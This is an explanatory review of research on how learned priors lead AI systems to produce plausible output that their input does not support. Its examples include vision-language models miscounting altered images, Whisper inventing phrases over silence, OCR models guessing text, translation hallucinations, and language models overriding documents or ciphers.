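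Some models can also detect the extra legs. Moondream-2B, a small model that gives the location of each object it counts, scored 74.36% on the same animals. In another test, a simple classifier could usually tell four-legged from five-legged mammals from an image encoder's output alone. The errors aren't limited to generated images, since accuracy was just as low on the game boards, which were drawn with code.

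*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can perceive the relevant details and still answer incorrectly. It first asked five VLMs about the visual evidence for each answer. Even when the models answered those questions correctly, their final answers were less accurate where the linguistic prior was very strong. Rewording the text to weaken the prior without changing the text's meaning sometimes changed the final answer.

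A question such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" may also be ambiguous, because it could be about the picture or about parrots in general. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Mean accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. A similar instruction added only 1.87 points on VLMBias. Misunderstanding the question can explain some of the errors, but these small gains suggest it does not explain most of them.

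### When the picture overrides the prior

VLMs also make the reverse error. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) showed five models altered versions of objects and asked what was usual for each object. The models' accuracy was only 17.7% to 55.7%, because they often reported what was in the image. They scored 86% to 96% when the image matched the usual answer or when the question was about the image. Models evidently do not always favour prior knowledge over the image, and they may have trouble using whichever one the question calls for.

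Colour seems easier to report than number. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models gave the altered colour for 64% to 79% of clear images. Naming an object with a usual colour, instead of leaving it unnamed, lowered the probability of the colour in the picture by only 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the models, making the colour less clear increased the prior's influence. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, although the clear images left little reason to rely on the prior at all.

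Even within one benchmark, results vary greatly by subject, so a single rate of prior dominance for a model would hide these differences. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered images from five domains. On counting, it answered correctly for 15.1% of the altered images and gave the usual answer for 84.5%, though it scored 93.2% on the originals. On industrial images, it answered correctly for 85.1% of the altered versions, compared with 72.6% of the originals.

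### Have newer models solved the problem?

Progress on VLMBias has been uneven. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5 to their comparison, it scored 30.72%, about 10 points more than o4-mini, the best of the original five models. More than half of that lead came from chess pieces, on which GPT-5 scored 84.72%, but it scored only 4.76% on animals. Grok 4 scored 17.71% overall, below o4-mini.

CounterCount has results for more recent models. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on altered ones. Both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on altered pictures than the best models with public weights, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). People score far higher on altered pictures than any of these models.

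The higher scores on CounterCount are not enough to show that models have improved since VLMBias, because many of CounterCount's alterations are more obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads, and its main results come from multiple-choice questions. However, mean accuracy on the altered pictures was only slightly lower without answer options, at 46.8%.

Larger models are not consistently better. In most of the model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size, but in the Gemma 3 family it fell. On atypical anatomy, the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models scored nearly the same, at 25.0% and 25.9%. In Vo and colleagues' tests of two older families, the larger models had higher bias rates. For example, the rate was 67.94% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 52.56% for the 7B version. Extra size may improve perception while also strengthening the prior, so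 its net effect could differ between families and tasks.

These comparisons leave out the strongest models of late 2026, and there is little other evidence about recent systems. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports industry-leading performance on VLMBias, but most models do badly on that benchmark, so the leading score could still be low.

Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, found that the model answered correctly for all four of his own altered drawings, including a six-legged cat. The drawings were much easier than the benchmark's pictures. The cat was made of simple ovals and lines, with the words "Count carefully!" printed beneath it, and the shoe meant to recall the Adidas logo did not carry the brand's name. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently count the parts in these drawings, but the drawings did little to evoke the usual number.

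## Why do speech recognisers and document readers write plausible text that is not in the input?

Speech recognisers and document readers are meant only to copy the words in a recording or a picture of a page. Many of them write with the same kind of decoder as an image captioning model. This decoder learns which words usually follow others, so it can produce a fluent sentence even when the input contains little or nothing to copy. Some of the text invented by Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, also seems to come from training recordings whose transcripts did not match the sound.

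### How recognisers turn sound into text

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings, mostly with transcripts that nobody had checked by hand. Whisper has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder both writes the transcript and estimates the probability that nobody is speaking (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*). Whisper uses this estimate to decide whether to discard a segment.

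The decoder predicts each token partly from the earlier ones, so it is also a language model. After "thank you for", the word "watching" is fairly likely whatever the recording contains. The text prior the decoder learns from its training transcripts is its *internal language model*. This prior helps it choose between phrases that sound almost the same, such as "the sky" and "this guy", but some decoding methods estimate the prior and subtract it from the decoder's scores.

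Recognisers that use *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) have no such decoder. For each short slice of sound, they estimate the probability of every symbol, including a "blank" that adds nothing to the text. The probability of a whole sequence of symbols is then a simple product:

P(a₁, a₂, …, a_T | audio) = P(a₁ | audio) × P(a₂ | audio) × … × P(a_T | audio)

Here a₁ is the symbol for the first slice and a_T the symbol for the last. The recogniser merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks to produce the text, so "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". No term in the product depends on earlier symbols. A CTC recogniser can still learn some regularities of language, because its encoder processes the whole recording and can use one sound to interpret another.

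A *transducer* combines features of both designs. One small network, the predictor, processes the text written so far, and another combines the result with the encoder's vector for the current slice of sound. A transducer therefore has an internal language model, but it works through the recording slice by slice and stops at the end. Whisper's decoder doesn't tie each word to a fixed moment in the recording, so it can keep writing after the speaker has stopped.

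### What researchers found in 2023 recordings

The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which ran 13,140 recordings, each about one sentence long, through Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

Whisper's invented text often changed from one run to the next, and the researchers used this to separate it from ordinary recognition errors. They transcribed the recordings twice and looked for transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts were nearly right up to that point, but one then added text about mixing softened butter in a large bowl, and the other added text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

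After checking the candidates by hand, the researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained potentially harmful content. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. In 8%, the text imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address. The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both runs.

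These figures come from a version of Whisper that OpenAI has since updated. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations.

They also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen recordings that Whisper had failed on. Another service might have failed on different ones.

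Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and their recordings contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also included the number of words and the speaker's background, recordings with a larger share of time without voice were more likely to contain hallucinations. The 26-point difference between the groups would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28% in that model. Pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because within each group, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly more time without voice than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia).

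### Why silence becomes "thank you for watching"

Recordings without speech are a more direct test, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on more than 300,000 such recordings, including street noise, animal sounds and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them.

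The same invented phrases often recurred. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Less common outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit that volunteers add to video subtitles. Nobody says this credit aloud, so Whisper could hardly have learned it from correct transcripts. It probably learned it from subtitle files where a credit or a farewell appears over silence, music or noise. Koenecke and colleagues point instead to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. Those reports are weaker evidence because they don't show what Whisper was trained on.

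The sound in a file usually had little effect on the text Whisper invented, and the file's length had more. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to set lengths, fewer than a third of the invented texts matched the text for the original file. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips, which are the longest it can process at once.

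Some invented text does reflect the sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog". The encoder had evidently detected the dog, but the model mistakenly wrote a word for it in a transcript of speech.

The researchers also added noise or silence to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Loops or known stock phrases appeared in 0.3% of transcripts when they added one second and 44.5% when they added thirty. This supports the link between long pauses and hallucination that the aphasia study could only suggest, though most pauses in conversation are much shorter than thirty seconds.

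Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" appeared in 67.5% of Whisper's hallucinations after added silence, but in only 21.6% after other added sounds. If silence was often paired with these phrases in training, Whisper learned a false association, and it may be responding to the silence rather than overriding it with a prior. Bad training labels would then be as much a cause of these hallucinations as the internal language model.

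To catch such cases, Whisper by default discards a segment if the estimated probability of no speech is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the words is below −1. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), this filter often fails because Whisper may assign a high probability to the invented words and a low one to the absence of speech. Either is enough for the text to pass.

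### Inventions in real speech

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) examines how often recognisers invent words while someone is talking, which tests on noise and silence cannot show. Annotators compared the output of seven recognisers with 3,611 recordings from company earnings calls and marked any words that had no counterpart in the audio.

All seven recognisers hallucinated, on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the recordings. These rates are far higher than in normal use, because the researchers chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed. The results show that the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's models. Three of the recognisers came from Nvidia, and one of those, a transducer called Parakeet, hallucinated on 33.7% of the recordings, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3.

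Most hallucinations were short. On average, each recogniser's ten most common phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations, and for Parakeet the figure was 83%. Phrases such as "thank you" and "okay" appeared in the lists of all seven recognisers, as did "ahead" and "question", which are common in earnings calls, where an operator might say "go ahead" or introduce the next question. This pattern is consistent with the recognisers filling unclear moments with words that suit the conversation, but the annotations cannot establish the cause.

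Whisper's own confidence was also a poor indicator of hallucinations in these recordings. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect the hallucinations that Whisper large-v3 produced there. A classifier that used only Whisper's three built-in warning signals had an F1 score of 23.6%, compared with 62% to 66% for one that used the decoder's internal states. The states therefore contain information about hallucinations that the warning signals lack. However, they also represent the words themselves, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise stock phrases.

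Speech recognisers hallucinate more on unfamiliar recordings. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested about 20 recognisers on audiobooks, medical consultations, court hearings and other recordings. They compared internal representations to estimate how much each collection differed from the audiobooks. The hallucination rate rose more on collections that differed more, with a correlation of 0.91.

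Ordinary errors also rose, as measured by the *word error rate* (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken). But the two rates don't always rise together. Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate on medical consultations (19.2%) as on US Supreme Court hearings (18.8%), but it hallucinated on 4.5% of the medical recordings and 15.4% of the court ones. These hallucination rates are approximate because Atwany and colleagues classified the errors with a language model, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a human judge in about 60% of cases. Two human judges agreed with each other in 71%.

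Many of the errors that recognisers make on unfamiliar recordings could be perception failures, because an encoder may extract less information from speech in an unfamiliar accent or a noisy room. These errors therefore do not show that recognisers rely too much on their priors.

Atwany and colleagues also found that encoder-only recognisers had few hallucinations relative to their other errors. This fits the idea that a decoder's language model contributes to hallucination, but the ratio is low partly because these recognisers make more errors of other kinds. On recorded meetings, the encoder-only model HuBERT hallucinated on 29.5% of the clips, compared with 10.1% for Whisper large-v3.

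### What happens when the text no longer depends on the sound

If hallucinations occur because the text no longer depends on the sound, deliberately breaking that link should produce them. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on two Nvidia recognisers, one a CTC model and the other a transducer, whose encoders have 17 or 18 processing blocks. They skipped one block at a time by passing its input straight to the next stage.

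Skipping a middle block had little effect, but skipping the last one made the output almost unrelated to the speech. The share of transcripts that an automatic test flagged as divergent rose by 94 to 99 percentage points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 points in the transducer, depending on the type of recording.

However, the output was not fluent. A language model judged 354 transcripts from this and related experiments and classed none of them as fluent inventions. After losing its last block, the CTC model mostly wrote garbled fragments that still resembled the sounds, while the transducer repeated itself. So, at least in these models, losing the link to the sound is not enough to produce a plausible false sentence.

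A stronger internal language model may also be necessary, which would help explain why Whisper's made-up text is so fluent. The experiment did not include Whisper, so it could not test this. Skipping a block also gives the rest of the model an input unlike any it received in training, whereas noise or an accent may change the encoder's output more subtly.

The study also casts doubt on automatic counts of hallucinations. The test flagged a transcript when it shared no run of four words with the correct text. When Sayed and colleagues had the language model check the flagged transcripts from the intact recognisers, only 1 of 185 from the CTC model and 8 of 116 from the transducer were fluent inventions. Most of the others were minor mistakes in short sentences. For example, one transcript had "pay" instead of "paid" in "fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to luna". Every run of four words in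 that sentence includes "paid", so that one error was enough to trigger the flag.

The researchers also estimated, from a sample of unflagged transcripts, that the test caught only about 22% of the transducer's fluent inventions. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few cases.

Fluent text that a recogniser invents can still resemble the audio. In one transcript, "look like a dinosaur" became "look like a diamond sword". The phrases sound similar enough to suggest that the recogniser misrecognised the word and produced familiar words that fit the sound, so both perception and the prior probably contributed to the error.

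### How well do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to use a separate program, called a *voice activity detector*, to remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech before Whisper processes it. In a test by Barański and colleagues on speech with added noise, the detector Silero reduced the share of transcripts with loops or stock phrases from 21.3% to 0.2%. The word error rate, which can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the share of transcripts with loops or stock phrases only to 12.5%.

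Another option is to delete loops and known stock phrases from the finished transcript. In the same test, this reduced the word error rate to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when combined with Silero. The researchers left "thank you" off the list of phrases to delete because people also say it in real speech, although it was the most common invented phrase.

More recent methods change Whisper's internal states while it runs. Aparin and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the encoder's vectors as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified the features that best predicted hallucination and shifted them in the direction associated with correct rejection. Changing 25 features reduced Whisper small's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 72.63% to 14.11%, and the best setting for large-v3 reduced its rate from 86.88% to 27.33%.

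The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the language. With Whisper small, the word error rate on clear English speech rose from 3.5% to 4.5%, but the share of wrong characters on one Chinese test rose from 22% to 79%, which makes the method in this form unusable for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the large rise in Chinese errors was partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech.

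Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed the decoder. They compared its states on non-speech files that produced text with its states on files that Whisper correctly rejected, and then removed the main directions in which the two differed. One version applies the change to every recording, and a "gated" version applies it only when Whisper already assigns some probability to the absence of speech. They compared these with other remedies on Whisper large-v3:

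| Remedy | Non-speech files that produced text | Word error rate on clear speech | Clear speech wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Deleting stock phrases | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated change to the decoder | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Change applied to every recording | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The first column is an average over three collections of sounds. The voice activity detector seems the best choice for most purposes because it prevented nearly as many inventions as the gated method and discarded no clear speech. But it cannot remove words that Whisper invents while someone is speaking.

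Lowering the threshold of Whisper's existing no-speech filter can also help. For the medium-sized model, discarding segments with a no-speech probability above 0.4 instead of 0.6 reduced the hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, and the lower threshold rejected only 0.8% of real speech. This suggests that Whisper often computes some evidence that nobody is speaking but does not use it in its output, as in a utilisation failure.

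Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare. Without any remedy, Whisper small's rate on the same collection of city sounds was 67% in Aparin and colleagues' tests and 12% in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's. The first group counted a file if it passed either part of Whisper's filter, while the second discarded any output with a high probability of no speech.

### Recognisers built on large language models

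Many newer recognisers replace the decoder with a general-purpose language model. Most VLMs have the same design, but with an encoder for images instead of sound. Training the language model on so much text may again strengthen its prior. The model has also learned to translate and follow instructions, so these recognisers can also fail in new ways.

*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure in recent systems such as Qwen3-ASR and Kimi-Audio. When a speaker mixes Chinese and English, the system may translate part of the sentence instead of transcribing it. If the speaker says "please translate", it may follow the instruction. It may also repeat a phrase many times or leave out most of what the person said. The researchers selected examples of these failures, so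 their results cannot be used to estimate how common the failures are.

Obeying a spoken request instead of transcribing it differs from the other failures. The system has to recognise the words to follow them, so the evidence reached the language model. The system then does the wrong task, and a learned habit of following instructions probably explains this better than an expectation about which words come next.

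Kuang and colleagues' remedy takes the tokens that have at least 55% of the top token's probability and chooses the one that best matches the sound. This removed 39% to 57% of the failures, according to an automatic detector, and had little effect on the transcription of ordinary speech. But a closer check of the 3,997 apparently repaired transcripts found that only 28.8% were faithful to the recording, while 52.0% contained ordinary errors and the rest still had hallucinations. When the researchers chose tokens only by their match with the sound, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. Their measure of the match is crude, but the result shows that the system depends heavily on its language model even when it works well.

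A larger language model may make a speech recogniser invent text more often. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built recognisers around language models of three sizes. As the size increased from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the reported hallucination rate rose from 8.7% to 12.8%, while the word error rate on the same clear recordings fell from 6.6% to 4.7%. Atwany and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger Whisper models generally hallucinated less. This may be because a larger Whisper model has a larger encoder as well as a larger decoder, whereas Yan and colleagues enlarged only the language model.

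These hallucination rates are difficult to interpret. Yan and colleagues define a hallucinated word as a type of added word and divide the number of hallucinated words by the number of words spoken, so the hallucination rate cannot be higher than the rate of added words. Yet for their basic recogniser they report a hallucination rate of 52% and an added-word rate of only 3.7%. They may have used a different denominator from the one they describe, in which case the increase with model size might not mean that larger models invented more words overall.

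When the basic recogniser wrote words that matched the recording, its deeper layers put considerable attention weight on the sound, but when it invented words, nearly all the weight was on text. This is consistent with a prior replacing the evidence. The shift could also be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since a model that keeps writing after the speech has ended has no relevant sound to attend to.

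### When the prompt contradicts the recording

Audio-language models answer questions about recordings, and their prompts can also include text. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave seven of these models recordings with false descriptions, and warned in the prompt that the description might be inaccurate. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's accuracy fell from 87.5% without a description to 1.5% with a false one. Audio Flamingo 2 was the most resistant on these questions, but its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

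As with the VLMs that Barua and colleagues tested, the models may be responding to stronger evidence rather than a learned prior. But the warning in the prompt makes such complete trust harder to justify, and the models may well have learned in training that text in a prompt is usually right. The experiment did not measure that expectation separately.

### Can a document reader read random letters?

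Document readers have the same problem. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a picture of a page into as few as 64 image tokens, and a language model reconstructs the text from them. A high score could mean that the tokens preserve the letters, or that the language model is good at guessing the text.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this by making the text harder to guess. They started with 112 pages of ordinary English and produced versions with absurd substitutes for some words, with the letters of some words shuffled, or with random strings of letters throughout. The table gives the precision of the output for three levels of compression:

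| Text on the page | Tiny (most compressed) | Small | Base (least compressed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters only | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from guessing. The fall from 88% to 20% shows that the Tiny mode depends heavily on the regularities of English, but random letters are also harder to read for other reasons, so the fall does not show that the prior overrode clear evidence.

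Random strings are harder to read partly because they contain more information. A letter chosen at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case letters carries 5.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English carries perhaps one or two, because the context makes it partly predictable. A small set of image tokens might therefore hold enough information to identify an English sentence but not a random string of the same length. In that case, the errors on random text would be perception failures. The results fit this explanation: the gap between ordinary and random text shrinks from 68 points in the Tiny mode to 36 in the Base mode, which uses more image tokens.

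Random strings are also unfamiliar to the encoder, which learned mostly from real text. Mixed case makes them harder to read, because letters such as "c" and "C" differ mainly in size. Page layout can also cause errors. MinerU, which locates blocks of text before reading them, scored under 10% on the random pages because it treated the whole page as one block.

PaddleOCR-v5, which also separates finding the text from reading it, scored 89.5% on the random pages, only 4.9 points below its score on ordinary text, so the letters were legible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM, lost 51 points. Extreme compression is therefore not the only cause of the problem, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the language model and how much from the encoders.

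Nearly correct words test the conflict between prior and input better than random strings do, because the prior favours a specific word. DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr" as "expected". If it had misread every shuffled word and nothing else, shuffling 10% of the words would have lowered precision by roughly 10 points. Precision fell by 11.3 points in Tiny mode and 3.9 in Base mode. The model apparently got almost none of the altered words right in Tiny mode, which compresses images the most, and probably copied more than half of them correctly in Base mode, which uses more image tokens.

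## Do translation systems, text-only language models and robot policies fail in the same way?

Translation systems, text-only language models and robot policies fail in only partly the same way. All three sometimes produce something familiar that their input does not support. The neglected input may be a source sentence, a document, one changed word in a puzzle or an instruction to a robot. The evidence that a learned prior is responsible is strongest for altered puzzles and weaker for translation, where the source can still have considerable influence on output unrelated to it.

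### Fluent translations of something else

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) give the example of a German complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. Their model translated this as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." It kept the city and replaced the rest with a generic hotel description.

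Hallucinations are rare in machine translation. Guerreiro and colleagues used automatic detectors to search about 1.3 million translations and had professional translators check 3,415 of them, many chosen because they looked suspicious. The translators confirmed 294 hallucinations, of which 86 were repetitive loops and most of the rest were fluent. They judged 60% of the 3,415 translations correct.

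For most source sentences, a translation model without access to the source would not strongly favor one particular translation. Researchers therefore cannot simply count how often it gives the prior answer, as they can with "two" for the number of legs on a peacock. The model's prior is mainly about which words tend to follow which, so researchers have tried to measure how much each word of a translation depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far.

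### Dividing a prediction between the source and the translation so far

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) adapted *layerwise relevance propagation*, which starts with the score of the model's top-ranked next token and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides every unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and two inputs raised its value by 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. In the paper's version, an input that lowered the value receives nothing.

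The total stays the same at every step, so the final shares can be written as:

source contribution + contribution of the translation so far = 1

The first token of a translation can depend only on the source, so the source's contribution starts at 1. It tends to fall as the translation gets longer, even when nothing is wrong, so a low value late in a sentence is not by itself a sign of hallucination.

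Voita and colleagues then gave an English–French model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as its translation so far. The source's contribution dropped sharply at all later positions, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. A single wrong token can apparently make the model continue the French text instead of translating the English.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar effect with another method, ALTI+, which estimates each input's contribution from how close its vector is to a layer's combined output vector. They inserted an unknown-word marker into the output of a German–English model and selected cases in which an acceptable translation became almost entirely wrong. In those cases, the model largely ignored the source.

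The source also contributed much less when a multilingual model translated English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that text in a language the model has rarely seen may disrupt it much as the inserted marker did, though they did not test this.

Both experiments interfered with the translation itself. After an unrelated beginning, no continuation could be both natural and faithful to the source, so relying on the earlier words is not clearly a mistake. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, changed the source instead and let the model write the whole translation. They misspelled or capitalised some words, or inserted a token at the start. This gave them 2,200 cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation of an English sentence turned into something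 almost unrelated. In one case, when they removed a few letters from a text about Republicans living abroad, the model produced a notice about website administrators' right to delete comments.

The source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to the original translations, by about 0.1, but the clearer difference was in how that contribution was distributed across source words. In a normal translation, different source words become important as the sentence proceeds. During hallucinations, the distribution barely changed from one step to the next, and a few tokens near the beginning of the source had most of the influence.

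Xu and colleagues used these patterns to train a small detector and tested it on hallucinations in unaltered text. It scored the hallucination higher than a non-hallucinated translation in 91% of random pairings for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese. Without the measure of how little the distribution changed, the figures fell to 77% and 80%. A large source contribution therefore does not show that a model is translating the source. People can easily read the misspelled sentences, but the encoder may not have represented them properly, so some of these errors could be perception failures.

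Simpler signs of hallucination are less reliable. Earlier researchers treated heavy attention to the marker that ends the source sentence as a possible sign of hallucination, but almost all the translations that Guerreiro and colleagues flagged this way were correct. A possible explanation from ALTI+ is that models seem to attend to this marker when the next word depends mainly on the translation so far, which can be normal.

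Studies disagree on whether a translation model's own confidence can be used to detect hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues found that low average log-probability was the best available sign of hallucination when there was no correct translation to compare against. In Xu and colleagues' tests on German legal text, the same measure did worse than chance. The model sometimes gave low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words, and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words. A detector based on probability can therefore share the prior that helped cause the error.

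### When a document contradicts a remembered fact

Text-only language models often answer questions about a document in the prompt. Here the document is the evidence, and the facts the model learned in training are the prior.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts between what a model had learned and the passage it was given. They took questions that the model answered correctly from a passage and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

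They summarised the results with a *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model keeps the original answer in 20% of cases and gives the new one in 50%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name, which were common. Models trained on the Natural Questions dataset kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. The ratio was highest for questions seen in training and rose as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

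The new name seems to have affected the model even when it did not change the answer. For training-set questions on which the model kept the original answer, its confidence was lower with the altered passage in 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is consistent with evidence reaching the model but being outweighed by a prior.

However, swapping one name in a passage gives rather weak evidence for the new answer. The rest of the passage about 1917 still fits Germany, and people who checked a sample of altered passages found the new answer in only 82%, compared with 91% for the originals. These models were also trained with only one retrieved passage per question. If that passage often lacked the answer, learning to rely on memory would have been useful. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found little memorisation in models that received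 several passages from a good search system.

Better-written evidence has a much larger effect. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the prompt 96% of the time when it contained a fluent passage supporting the false answer. This matches the results for VLMs given misleading passages.

A model can also rely too much on a document. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. VLMs make a similar mistake when they are asked for an object's usual colour and report its altered colour instead. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictions lowered accuracy on every kind of task that needed knowledge, even with prompts to rely only on the passage, but not on tasks that mainly involved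 copying from the passage.

Some newer tests use invented facts. *MemoReason* (2026) builds real and fictitious documents from the same templates, keeping the text structure and question logic the same, and finds that models perform worse on the fictitious ones. But an invented document doesn't necessarily contradict anything the model remembers. The gap may exist because memory helps with real documents, rather than because it overrides the content of fictitious ones.

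Questions with a false premise are harder because the model must use some remembered facts and set others aside. For example, which country's laws would apply in Paris if the city were in Italy? In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found that models often used only their stored knowledge on questions like this.

### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

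A prior can also affect tasks in which the input fully determines the answer. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a coded message has only one correct decoding. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

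McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, which is the output that maximises:

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that decodes imperfectly gives some wrong answers a first factor above zero, and it can then choose a wrong answer that is more familiar than the correct one.

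GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" in one coded message as "Annabeth". Suppose its decoding favoured "Annathon" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. The combined odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. McCoy and colleagues do not assume that the model performs this calculation.

The less probable sentences had words replaced with unlikely ones of the same length, and the least probable set also had its word order shuffled, so all the sentences needed about the same amount of letter decoding. In a separate test, GPT-4 could spell almost all of the 1,000 words, so it had information about their letters but could not shift them reliably. This kind of error is not clearly a perception failure or a utilisation failure, because the model may have the coded letters but never decode them.

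The errors can be as fluent as those of a translation system. When GPT-4 decoded a message written with a shift of 12 places, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is far more common online, so the frequency of the task matters as well as the probability of the answer.

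Training models to reason before answering reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was improbable. On rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from second letters instead of first letters, o1 did almost as well as on the usual versions, but the gap reappeared on harder versions of some tasks.

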